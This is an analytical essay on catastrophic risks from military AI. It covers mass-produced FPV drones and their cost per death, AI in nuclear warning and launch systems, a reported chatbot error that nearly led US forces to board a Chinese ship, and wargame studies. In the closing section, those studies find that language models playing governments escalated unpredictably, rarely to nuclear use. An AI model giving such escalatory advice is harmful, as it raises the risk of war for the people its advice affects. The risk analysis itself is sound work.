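In 2023, Maas and colleagues doubted that anyone could obtain enough autonomous weapons for a catastrophic attack. They relied on a 2019 forecast by Jane's, a defence information company, that buyers worldwide would purchase about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. But they acknowledged that a motivated state could expand production, and that the consumer drone industry, which sold about five million machines in 2020, could make such an attack possible if it switched entirely to autonomous weapons.

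Ukraine and Russia have since built industries of that size for war. Their main product is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers while wearing goggles that show live video from its camera. Ukraine made between 3,000 and 5,000 of them in 2022 and about three million in 2025, according to Just Security. A Ukrainian-language report, RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (2026), puts Ukraine's output for 2026 at eight to nine million. The same report quotes a statement by Ukraine's General Staff that Russia planned to make more than seven million this year.

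At eight million a year, Ukraine makes 2,000 attack drones in a little over two hours. The 2019 Janes forecast probably counted larger military aircraft, so it may have been reasonable for those, but it was a very poor guide to how many weapons a country could make. Ukraine could make even more. In July, President Zelensky said the country was making 10 million drones of all kinds a year and aimed to make 20 million, according to *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026). Janes reported that a year earlier he had told a NATO forum that Ukraine could build about eight million unmanned systems a year but lacked the money.

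Not every large military power has this capacity. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the United States makes only about 100,000 combat drones a year.

Data from the war can also be used to check Aguirre's success rate. Ukraine rewards its units for strikes they can prove on video. *Army of Drones Bonus program delivers results* (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence) counts 819,737 such strikes in 2025, which killed or critically wounded nearly 240,000 Russian soldiers. The armed forces expected to receive three million FPV drones that year (Hubina, 2025, *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*). Dividing the three million drones by the 240,000 soldiers gives about 12.5 drones for each soldier killed or critically wounded.

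This ratio is rough. Other kinds of drones made some of the strikes, some FPV drones probably remained in storage, and crews aimed many others at vehicles. The Polish research centre OSW (2025) expected Ukraine to produce a little over two million FPV drones in 2025, which would lower the ratio to about eight. The casualty figures come from a government at war, and an unknown share of the wounded survived.

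Hit rates are higher than kill rates. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026) cites Ukrainian sources that usually put the effectiveness of FPV drones between 20 and 50 per cent. In the paper's model of attacks on armoured vehicles, which uses illustrative values, half the drones disable an ordinary vehicle without jamming or return fire, but only about 19 per cent disable a well-defended one. Aguirre's figure of 50 per cent is therefore reasonable for undefended targets but generous for defended ones.

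The price of an FPV drone has not fallen to $100. Just Security puts it at $300 to $400, and the lethality paper at about $1,200. The table below uses $400 and follows Aguirre in doubling the price to cover delivery. Its last row counts every critically wounded soldier as a death, which makes the drones look deadlier than they are.

| Assumptions | Drones per death | Cost per death | One million deaths | Ten million deaths |
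|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre: $100 each, half succeed | 2 | $400 | 2 million drones, $400 million | 20 million drones, $4 billion |
| $400 each, one in five succeeds | 5 | $4,000 | 5 million drones, $4 billion | 50 million drones, $40 billion |
| $400 each, Ukraine's ratio for 2025 | 12.5 | $10,000 | 12.5 million drones, $10 billion | 125 million drones, $100 billion |

Each death costs up to 25 times more in the new rows than in Aguirre's calculation. Yet Russia and Ukraine together now make about 15 million FPV drones a year, more than the last row requires for a million deaths. The number of drones needed is therefore no longer a convincing objection at that threshold, though it is still a serious one at higher thresholds. At Ukraine's ratio, killing ten million people would take more than eight years of the two countries' combined production. Killing 10 per cent of humanity would take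 1.6 billion drones even on Aguirre's assumptions, more than a century of their current output.

Figures for 2026 also suggest that deaths may not rise in proportion to the number of weapons. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that drone deliveries through the ministry's procurement agency reached almost 3.7 times their level in the same period of 2025. *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, 2026) reports that drones killed or seriously wounded about 193,500 soldiers between January and mid-July. That is roughly 30,000 a month, only about 50% more than the 20,000 a month in 2025.

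The periods do not match exactly, and crews aimed a larger share of this year's strikes at things other than people. Still, soldiers have probably become harder to find. Russian assaults used to involve groups of 30 to 50 men, and RBC-Ukraine attributes the change since then to the number of drones. Civilians in a city could not adapt as quickly as soldiers, but they too would hide after the first attack.

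### The limits that remain

People still steer most of these weapons, and this is the most important limit. War on the Rocks describes the usual FPV drone as a single-use weapon that its operator flies into the target. The lethality paper reports that each drone typically needs its own skilled pilot and that only a few models can work as a swarm. In Kallenborn's terms, Ukraine and Russia use drones "en masse" rather than in swarms. The war has shown that a state can make millions of weapons, but using them still takes an army, so the war has not confirmed the main step in Aguirre's argument.

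This limit could disappear faster than the others, because removing it depends mostly on software. Russia's Lancet can reportedly already choose its own targets, and Ukraine's security council lists AI among the features of its newer FPV drones (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, 2026, *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025*). Kallenborn's doubts about telling soldiers from civilians give a law-abiding army a reason to keep its pilots, but an attacker who wanted to kill civilians would have no such reason. Aguirre also points out that making a weapon effective may be much simpler than making it obey the laws of war.

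Range is a firmer limit. FPV crews usually work 10 to 15 kilometres behind the front, and their drones threaten an area of at most 20 to 30 kilometres. An attacker would have to bring the drones close to a distant city before using them against it. Aguirre allows for this only by doubling the price, and that doubling is probably the weakest number in his calculation.

Long-range drones avoid the problem but are much scarcer. In August 2026 Ukraine was making about 300 a day and planned to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* cites a British study finding that about a tenth hit their targets even when they overwhelm or break through the defences. At 300 drones a day, that means about 11,000 hits a year. To kill a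 million people in a year, each hit would have to kill about 90, or about 27 if Ukraine made 1,000 drones a day.

Actual drone attacks kill far fewer people. Russia launched 162 drones at Ukraine on the night before 28 November 2026, and all Russian attacks over the preceding day killed 10 people (Hodunova, 2026, *Russian attacks kill 10, injure 55 across Ukraine over past day*). A day later, Russia claimed to have shot down 1,017 Ukrainian drones in a single night (Culverwell, 2026, *Russia claims over 1,000 Ukrainian drones downed in one night*). Neither side uses these drones only to kill as many people as possible, so the figures understate how many a deliberate massacre could kill. But they do show that a thousand drones launched in one night don't necessarily kill anywhere near a thousand people.

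Defences have grown along with the attacks. Terajima (2026), in *Russian attacks across Ukraine injure 30 over past day*, reports that Ukraine shot down 161 of 186 attack drones on one November night. According to Just Security, Ukrainian firms were making up to 1,000 interceptor drones a day by early 2026, and in February these accounted for 70 per cent of the long-range Shahed drones brought down in the Kyiv region. Turchin expected defences to lag because they cost more and take longer to build. Interceptors weaken his argument, since a factory that makes cheap attack drones can also make cheap defensive ones. But Ukraine had years of war to build these defences, and most cities have nothing similar.

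Maas and colleagues also point out that the states best able to build such arsenals already own deadlier weapons. They cite a cost of $48.5 million for an American Minuteman III missile with three nuclear warheads. Aguirre cites an estimate that one 100-kiloton warhead could kill 200,000 people in San Francisco. Killing as many with drones would cost $80 million on his assumptions and $2 billion at Ukraine's ratio. Drones are therefore cheaper only for a state without nuclear weapons, which would otherwise have to pay for a whole nuclear programme and obtain materials that other governments control.

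Leaders' willingness to use a weapon matters as well as its cost. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, partly because the consequences would be so extreme. If Aguirre is right that leaders would feel freer to use drones, drones could kill more people despite being less destructive. That is a reason to take them seriously even where missiles are cheaper per death.

### Who might use them, and against whom

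A terrorist group is the least likely user to reach a million deaths. Even on Aguirre's assumptions, it would need two million weapons, and Maas and colleagues think it would struggle to prepare a global attack unnoticed. The attacks Kallenborn could find were much smaller. In January 2018, Syrian rebels sent 13 home-made drones against two Russian bases, and Russia reported no injuries. A group with better drones could kill many more people and still be far below the threshold. If it used drones to spread a disease, the disease would be the direct cause of the deaths, and the drones would only contribute.

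A state attacking a single city could conceivably kill 100,000 people. Maas and colleagues quote Kallenborn's view that swarms could match the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, though not modern thermonuclear weapons. Killing a million people would require bringing 2 million to 12.5 million drones within range while the city's defenders responded. The city would also have to be very large, and the deaths would all be in one region. Such an attack would fit Kallenborn's idea of mass destruction, but it would probably become a global catastrophe only if it started a wider war.

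A long war between industrial powers is different because the drones do not have to arrive together. According to Ukraine's figures, drones killed or badly wounded more than 430,000 Russian soldiers between January 2025 and mid-July 2026. At this year's pace, one side's drones alone would bring the total past a million after about three years. These figures include the wounded, the fighting is concentrated in one region, and people steered most of the weapons. But a war of this intensity on several continents could plausibly bring drone deaths above a million. If the drones chose their own targets, autonomous weapons would be a direct cause of a global catastrophe under the lowest threshold.

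Autonomous weapons would add to the risk mainly by making a world war more likely, longer or harder to stop, because most deaths in such a war would happen without them. The First World War killed about nine million soldiers without drones. Ukraine's security council describes FPV drones as a response to a shortage of artillery shells, so they have partly replaced another way of killing the same soldiers. They have not ended the war either, and RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* observes that Ukraine was still taking heavy casualties and slowly losing ground despite being a world leader in their use.

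Most of the remaining limits do not apply when a government uses autonomous weapons to kill its own people on a large scale. The government already controls the territory, so range hardly matters, and it can spread the killing over months. Its victims have no air defences. Kallenborn warned that some states might want swarms for genocide, because they could use software to try to identify members of an ethnic group by appearance. Maas and colleagues otherwise doubt that autonomous weapons could cause a global catastrophe in the near term, but they list mass repression and genocide among the exceptions that need more research.

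Mass killing is already possible without autonomous weapons. In Rwanda in 1994, the killers murdered at least half a million people in about 100 days, many of them with machetes, but they needed a great many participants. Soldiers and officials sometimes refuse to take part in a massacre or warn the victims, and Aguirre notes that a weapon is unlikely to disobey an order. Autonomous weapons could therefore make mass killing possible for a government that cannot find enough willing people. This is the most plausible way for them to cause a million deaths that would not otherwise happen. If all the victims lived in one country, however, the killing would not count as a global catastrophe under a definition that requires harm in several regions.

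## AI in nuclear warning, command and launch

Maas and colleagues consider the link between AI and nuclear weapons a more likely route to a global catastrophe than autonomous weapons. An army that wanted to kill a million people with drones would first have to build and deliver millions of them, whereas Russia and the United States could kill that many within an hour using nuclear warheads that are already on high alert. AI in a nuclear command system would contribute to the risk, and how much would depend on where in the system it is used and what people do with its output.

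A nuclear decision runs from the first sensor reading to the launch order. The American process is by far the best documented.

### From sensor to warning

Computers have filtered missile warnings from the start. Hays recounts that the first American missile-warning radars used automatic signal processing to pick out possible launches from cluttered radar signals. By the 1970s, satellite software could recognise the infrared signature of a rocket's exhaust. Machine learning would do the same job using patterns learned from examples, such as the heat signatures of earlier launches.

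Agahi adds that AI could monitor the sensors themselves for odd readings that point to broken equipment. That might have helped in June 1980, when a faulty computer chip made American warning screens show erratically changing numbers of incoming missiles. Software could have flagged this immediately, because no real attack would look like that.

The US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with AI that picks out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings, and Northrop Grumman was developing a filter for false tracks in 2024. No public information shows whether either system now handles live nuclear warnings.

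A filter can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real launch. Developers can reduce false alarms by making the software harder to trigger, but it will then miss more real launches. Reducing both kinds of error requires a better classifier. Software that has learned to ignore reflections and debris might also ignore a new type of weapon if it looks different from the missiles in the training data.

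The main American infrared warning satellites are formally certified, which is meant to guarantee that they work exactly as intended even under attack. The Pentagon is adding large networks of smaller satellites, which are harder to destroy, but Hays warns that it is deploying such networks faster than anyone can settle how to certify them. A report from the certified satellites might be enough on its own to wake the president, and Hays asks how much weight lower-quality data should get. Software that merges both kinds of data into one picture could hide the difference in quality from the officers who most need to know it.

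### Judging whether the alarm is real

American officials assess an alarm in a series of conferences over secure lines. In the first, they examine the warning data. If the evidence grows stronger, more senior officials join a missile attack conference to prepare a response, and a final conference oversees the sending of orders. The system also requires evidence from independent kinds of sensor. The 1979 training-tape alarm reached only the first conference.

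At the warning stage, AI could combine satellite, radar and intelligence data faster than people can, and in September 2026 the Pentagon sought bids for such a system. Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, already uses AI for some analysis. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball, quotes the head of the command as saying in March that AI was now "integral" to its mission and helped interpret large streams of data. Those data could include missile warnings or only routine intelligence.

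Software that is good at detecting launches may still be poor at judging whether a launch is an attack. Agahi points out that this judgement depends on the political and military situation, and a system trained on sensor data may have no information about that.

In the best-known example, a Soviet satellite warning system reported on 26 September 1983 that the United States had launched several intercontinental missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that it was a false alarm. According to War on the Rocks, he thought the number of missiles was suspiciously low, and early-warning radars had not detected them, so he reported a malfunction to his superiors. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write in *Delegating Destruction* that he chose not to report the warning. In both accounts, he did not tell his superiors that an attack was under way. The satellites had apparently mistaken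 sunlight reflected from clouds for missile exhaust.

People usually cite Petrov as a reason to keep humans in the loop. The incident supports that view, but it also supports building better software. With a classifier that could tell sunlight from missile exhaust, he would not have faced the decision, and it is easy to program a computer to check the radars. His other reason for doubting the warning is harder to automate, because it relied on an idea of what an American first strike would look like. We also can't infer from one officer's good judgement how often officers get it right. Someone else on duty that night might have passed the warning on, and Soviet leaders would have had minutes to decide how to respond.

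### False alarms and trust: a worked example

Nearly all such alarms are false, which gave Petrov another good reason for doubt. When attacks are extremely rare, even an accurate warning system produces mostly false alarms. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody outside these programmes knows the real ones and some may be unknowable.

Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is one in a million. The warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and it raises a false alarm once in 10,000 days, or about once in 27 years. Then

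share of alarms that are real = (0.000001 × 0.99) / (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.0098

About 1 per cent of alarms are real. An officer who disbelieved every alarm would almost always be right, but dismissing a real one could be disastrous.

Suppose that AI cuts false alarms tenfold without missing any more attacks. Suppose also that operators trust the new system more, so they wrongly accept 5 per cent of false alarms instead of 0.1 per cent.

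| | Older system | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | One in 10,000 days | One in 100,000 days |
| Share of all alarms that are real | About 1 per cent | About 9 per cent |
| Share of false alarms that operators accept | 0.1 per cent | 5 per cent |
| False alarms acted on | One in 10 million days | One in 2 million days |

The AI produces a tenth as many false alarms, which makes it ten times better by the usual measure. But operators are 50 times as likely to accept each one, so they act on false alarms five times as often. With a tenfold improvement, the AI makes things safer as long as operators accept fewer than 1 per cent of false alarms.

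The jump from 0.1 to 5 per cent is an assumption, and it may be too pessimistic. Experiments on automation bias give some reason to expect a rise, but they don't show how large it would be. Some extra trust would be reasonable, because an alarm from the new system is about nine times as likely to be real, but ten out of eleven alarms would still be false. Crews would also lose practice. Some officers will see a false alarm during their careers if one comes every 27 years, but hardly any will if one comes every 270 years, and the first one might be very convincing.

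No fixed level of trust in the machine can be right for both peace and crisis. Suppose that in a severe crisis the chance of an attack rises to one in a thousand per day. With the older system and the same rate of false alarms, about 91 per cent of alarms would then be real. Officers would have good reason to believe an alarm, which would make a false one especially dangerous.

A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose radar confirms 99 per cent of real attacks and wrongly confirms only 1 per cent of the satellites' false alarms. In peacetime, an alarm that both sensors report would have about a 50 per cent chance of being real, compared with 1 per cent for the satellites alone. If the same flawed model interpreted both sets of data and the radar seemed to confirm every false alarm, that chance would fall back to 1 per cent.

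### What AI could improve

In the same example, if crews stayed as sceptical as before, they would act on a false alarm once in 100 million days, which keeps the full tenfold improvement. Distinguishing missiles from harmless objects more accurately is therefore a real benefit, and it would be strange to reject it because people might misuse it. Training can affect how much crews trust the machine.

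AI could also give decision-makers more time to deliberate. A missile from a nearby submarine may leave only a few minutes between warning and impact. Hays suggests that well-designed AI could make the warning data clearer and so leave time for longer conferences with more decision-makers. But governments could lose the time saved in analysis by expecting a faster decision or adding more data to analyse. Kimball worries that speed will weaken human oversight of nuclear plans as well as of the decisions themselves.

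AI might also catch human mistakes, such as a tired officer misreading a screen. An AI with its own connection to the sensors could have shown that the 1979 NORAD missile alert came from a training tape.

These benefits will vary between countries. Schwartz and Horowitz note that faster data processing helps less against an enemy with a small arsenal, because there is less data to process.

### The leader's decision

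In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. A military aide stays nearby with a briefcase that holds war plans and secure communications equipment. The president confirms his identity with codes on a card and chooses from prepared options, which Strategic Command can adapt to the crisis.

AI could help planners adapt those options or estimate which American forces had survived a first strike. Hays also imagines software that works like a very fast wargame and predicts how an adversary would react to each move. Language models have sometimes chosen to escalate in simulated crises, so such predictions would need careful checking. There is no public evidence that any nuclear state uses AI to advise its leader on a launch. The US Air Force has a battle-management network that uses AI to shorten the time between detecting and attacking a target, but as of January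 2026 the network was not formally part of nuclear operations.

A decision aid can cause harm even when its facts are correct. The United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would launch before the first warheads land or afterwards, so a president could choose to wait. If developers judge a planning tool by how quickly it produces good strike options, it may present six ways to attack and omit the option of waiting. Someone in the room would then have to suggest it, and a president with ten minutes to decide might not notice that it was missing.

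### Sending the order, and the Soviet Perimeter system

Once the president has decided, the Pentagon's command centre sends the order as a short encrypted message by several routes at once, including satellites, radio, and aircraft that trail long antennas to reach submarines. Crews compare the message with sealed codes. At least two people must act together, and most warheads have an electronic lock that opens only with the right code. A president can recall bombers, but nobody can stop a land-based missile after launch.

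AI could route messages around jamming or damage and help to recognise forged orders. DARPA is developing software that autonomously defends military networks from cyberattack, though it isn't specific to nuclear networks. The design of the next generation of nuclear communications satellites, due by the 2030s, will leave room for AI. Errors at this stage could violate either half of the always/never rule, by blocking a genuine order or letting a false one through. Hays adds that designers deliberately made the locks on warheads slow, to leave time for a final human check. Using AI to remove such delays would therefore remove a safeguard.

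The Soviet Union went further than anyone else is known to have gone in automating this part of the process. Its Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, was supposed to guarantee retaliation even if an American attack killed the leadership. After someone activated it, Perimeter worked in steps:

1. It monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
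2. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership.
3. If the link was dead, it assumed that the leaders were too, and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

A human therefore still made the final decision. Perimeter followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning. Schwartz and Horowitz think it may still be active in some form.

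Perimeter was less reckless than its nickname suggests. It could activate only after an actual explosion, so a false missile warning like the one Petrov saw could not have set it off. A Soviet leader who trusted it also had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, since retaliation would follow even if he waited and died. But if a nuclear accident had coincided with a communications failure, an officer in a bunker would have had to decide whether to launch, with strong evidence of war and no superior to ask.

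Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States needs its own dead hand, because hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could leave too little time for a president to respond. Few scholars agree. Even those relatively optimistic about automation mostly see a substantial risk in removing humans from the launch decision.

### Whether automation makes nuclear threats more effective

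Perimeter was meant to deter an attack, but a government might also automate its weapons to get away with an attack of its own. Threatening a nuclear-armed country convincingly is hard because both sides know that carrying out the threat would invite retaliation. That risk does not affect a computer's decisions unless someone programs it to take retaliation into account. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to a game of chicken in which two drivers speed towards each other and one throws the steering wheel out of the window, so the other has to swerve.

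Survey experiments in Britain tested the idea. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, he announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence confirm that he has given the order.

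Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times. In the first two, each person read only one version. The second dropped a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision, which weakened the contrast between the versions. The participants in the third were Members of Parliament, and because there were so few of them, each read both versions in random order.

| Participants | Did automation make Russian nuclear use seem likelier? | Did it reduce support for defying the threat? | Did it make an accident seem likelier? |
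|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | Yes, by 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Yes | Not significantly | Yes |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No, about 39 per cent in both versions | Yes, by about 9 points | Not significantly |

In the first experiment, 20 per cent of participants strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11 per cent for the ordinary one. But opinion remained divided under both threats, with between 42 and 47 per cent supporting the use of force against the Russian troops.

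Automation made MPs less willing to defy Russia, even though they did not think it made a nuclear attack more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would be easier to use as an excuse for backing down. The data do not show which explanation is correct.

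Schwartz and Horowitz's *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), an August summary that simplifies the findings, reports that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. Among MPs, the group closest to real decisions, only the second finding holds. The scenario also removed the main doubt a real government would have, about whether Russia had really switched the system on. The experiments therefore provide moderate evidence that a leader could gain something from automating a threat, but they do not show that any leader would accept the loss of control.

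In the worked example, removing the operator raises the share of false alarms acted on from 0.1 per cent to 100 per cent. Over a 30-day crisis, the chance of an accidental launch would then be about 0.3 per cent with the older sensors and 0.03 per cent with the AI. Real sensors would probably do worse, because the system in the scenario also has to recognise strike aircraft in the middle of a war.

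### What governments have promised

Several nuclear states have promised to keep humans in control. The United States did so in its 2022 nuclear policy review, and Britain and France joined it that year in a statement on the need to "maintain human control" of nuclear launches, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, a 2024 article in War on the Rocks. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first such joint commitment by the United States and China. Russia, which has one of the two largest arsenals, has made no similar pledge, as Schwartz and Horowitz point out.

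Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 also states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It lists the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from commanders, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". These safeguards apply mainly after the president has decided, and do little to protect the warning that led to the decision. Strategic Command's pledge also mentions actions critical to "informing" the president, but it may not cover the assessment of warning data.

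In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications.

These commitments rule out a machine launching nuclear weapons by itself, which is valuable, especially if automated threats work. But they don't prevent a human from approving a launch because of a machine's false warning. In the worked example, a person accepts every alarm before anyone acts on it, with or without the AI, so a government could keep these commitments while the risk rose fivefold.

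It is hard to check whether a government has kept a pledge to keep humans in control. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they cannot show whether a command post's software requires human approval. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. One safeguard could be a rule that an AI assessment never counts as one of the two independent sources used to confirm an attack. Another could require officers to see the original sensor data before the software's conclusion.

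### Fail-safe reviews

A government can look for these problems in its own systems without waiting for an agreement. It can do this through fail-safe reviews, which are comprehensive, independent, periodic examinations of how well nuclear and related systems guard against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for every nuclear-armed country to conduct new reviews that account for AI.

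Isabelle Williams argues that older reviews relied on three assumptions that may no longer hold: that systems mostly behave as designed, that tests can establish whether they work, and that human judgement is central to decisions. She adds that the people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. The reviews she proposes would extend beyond the command system to intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, where AI can affect what leaders believe about a crisis long before anyone discusses a launch.

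A review of a warning system would have to test the crew as well as the software. Engineers can estimate the software's false-alarm rate by running it on years of recorded sensor data. Reviewers would have to stage false alarms to find out how often the crew accepts them. About 100 staged alarms would be enough to detect a crew that accepts 5 per cent of them. Showing that the rate is below the break-even point of 1 per cent would take about 300, all correctly rejected, because a crew that accepts 1 per cent of false alarms would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of rejecting all 300.

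A large military could stage that many exercises across many crews. Making them realistic is harder, because officers who suspect an exercise may reject a warning that they would believe during a real confrontation, and no reviewer can safely convince them that the missiles are real.

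## AI advice and intelligence in a crisis between nuclear powers

An AI system with no link to warning sensors or launch orders can still influence a nuclear crisis by supplying information that a commander acts on. During the American war with Iran in the spring of 2026, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo.

### The Chinese ship

CNN published the story on 18 September 2026. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, drew on four anonymous sources. Other outlets summarised their account, most fully ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), and the steps were roughly these:

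1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, which came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii.
2. The analyst entered it into a chatbot. The chatbot combined it with open sources and classified intercepts, and wrongly concluded that the cargo included components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, then circulated it.
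4. Commanders took the report as accurate. Military aircraft took off, and armed personnel got ready to board the ship.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked into the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and called off the boarding.

Two sources described the boarding party to CNN and two described the aircraft, according to the CNN passages in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). No official has confirmed any of it. The Pentagon and the Pacific branch did not respond to CNN, and Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

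CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. One source called the report "entirely false", but outsiders cannot check that. It is also unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one. That may not matter much, since a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial products.

The most important unknown is why officials took a second look. If a rule required them to trace the evidence before an armed boarding, the safeguard worked, though very late. If someone just happened to have doubts, the next false report might not be caught. CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, adds that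 the American military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. Both points make luck a more plausible explanation, but they don't settle the question.

### Did it nearly start a war?

One of the four sources said that the report "almost started a war". That is a prediction about what China would have done, and the rest of the story can be true even if the prediction is wrong. War would have followed only if the Americans had gone through with the boarding, China had responded with force instead of a protest, and the two governments had then failed to contain the fighting. A nuclear war would have required further decisions.

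Two earlier incidents suggest that China would probably have protested. In 1993 American officials insisted that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks, until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the planners had the wrong address for a Yugoslav arms agency. Both errors caused angry disputes, but neither led to fighting between the two countries.

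The old cases are an imperfect guide, because China's armed forces are far stronger now and the United States was already fighting a war in the region in 2026. Much would have depended on whether the crew resisted and whether Chinese warships were close enough to respond. On the public evidence, American forces came close to a serious diplomatic incident that carried some small chance of war. Officials caught the error in time, so The Maritime Executive calls the outcome "merely a misuse of resources".

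The case still matters for judging catastrophic risk, because the first steps of a pathway to catastrophe happened. A false statement from a chatbot reached commanders as ordinary intelligence, and they sent forces towards a ship belonging to a nuclear-armed state. Because people made every decision, promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons would not have helped. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven of the nine nuclear states, including Russia, as having said something of the kind.

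### Gaza and Minab

Nobody died because of the report on the Chinese ship. Military AI has contributed to much deadlier errors, but there was no evident way for those to cause a global catastrophe.

The Israeli magazine *+972* reported that in the early days of the war in Gaza, Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, the system that identified suspected members of Hamas. According to Keating, they did so despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time, and this contributed to the high number of civilian casualties. The Israeli military disputed this description in 2024, saying that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and did not contain a list of people approved for attack.

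On the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Maven, the American command and targeting system, helped the military strike about 1,000 targets that day. Keating considers outdated data the likely cause, and Maven's role is still in question. A human planner with the same old data might have chosen the same building, but a planner with fewer targets to prepare might have had time to check it. Palantir, which makes Maven, has since upgraded the system to recheck its underlying intelligence before it makes a recommendation.

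| | Lavender in Gaza | Maven and Minab | The Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software did | Marked people as suspected Hamas members | Helped to plan about 1,000 strikes in a day | Misidentified a cargo |
| Reported harm | Contributed to many civilian deaths | More than 150 deaths | None |
| What is disputed or unknown about AI's role | Whether it selected targets or only organised information | Whether Maven contributed to the error or old data alone explains it | How exactly the analyst used it |
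| Could the other side have retaliated with nuclear weapons? | No | No | Yes |

The chatbot has done the least harm of these systems, but it probably poses the greatest global catastrophic risk because the ship belonged to a nuclear power.

Whether an application counts as a global catastrophic risk depends on the adversary. Suppose American planners used Maven in a war with China, and its data still listed a site as an ordinary barracks after China had installed a nuclear command post there. A strike like the one on Minab could then look like the start of an attack on China's nuclear forces. Or suppose the ship had belonged to a country with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally. The same chatbot error might have led to an illegal boarding and perhaps some deaths, but a million deaths would have been very unlikely.

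Striking more targets makes such an error more likely. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the war against Iran, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). If one target in a thousand were wrong, that would mean ten mistaken strikes in a month. Each could be a tragedy like Minab in Iran, but in a war between nuclear powers, one of the ten might hit something that the other side considers essential to its deterrent.

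The wars in Gaza and Iran carried some nuclear risk, since either could have drawn in other powers. But nobody has described a plausible way for a particular Lavender or Maven error to lead to nuclear war.

### Language models in simulated crises

The chatbot in the ship case gave false information but did not recommend any action. Researchers have mostly studied a different danger, that language models might give aggressive advice. They usually test for this by having a model play the role of a government in a crisis.

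Two studies from 2024 set the pattern for later studies. Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented nations in a wargame. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases their arms races ended in nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with details of the scenario. The models in both studies are now long out of date, but the comparison with human experts is still valuable because most later studies lack one.

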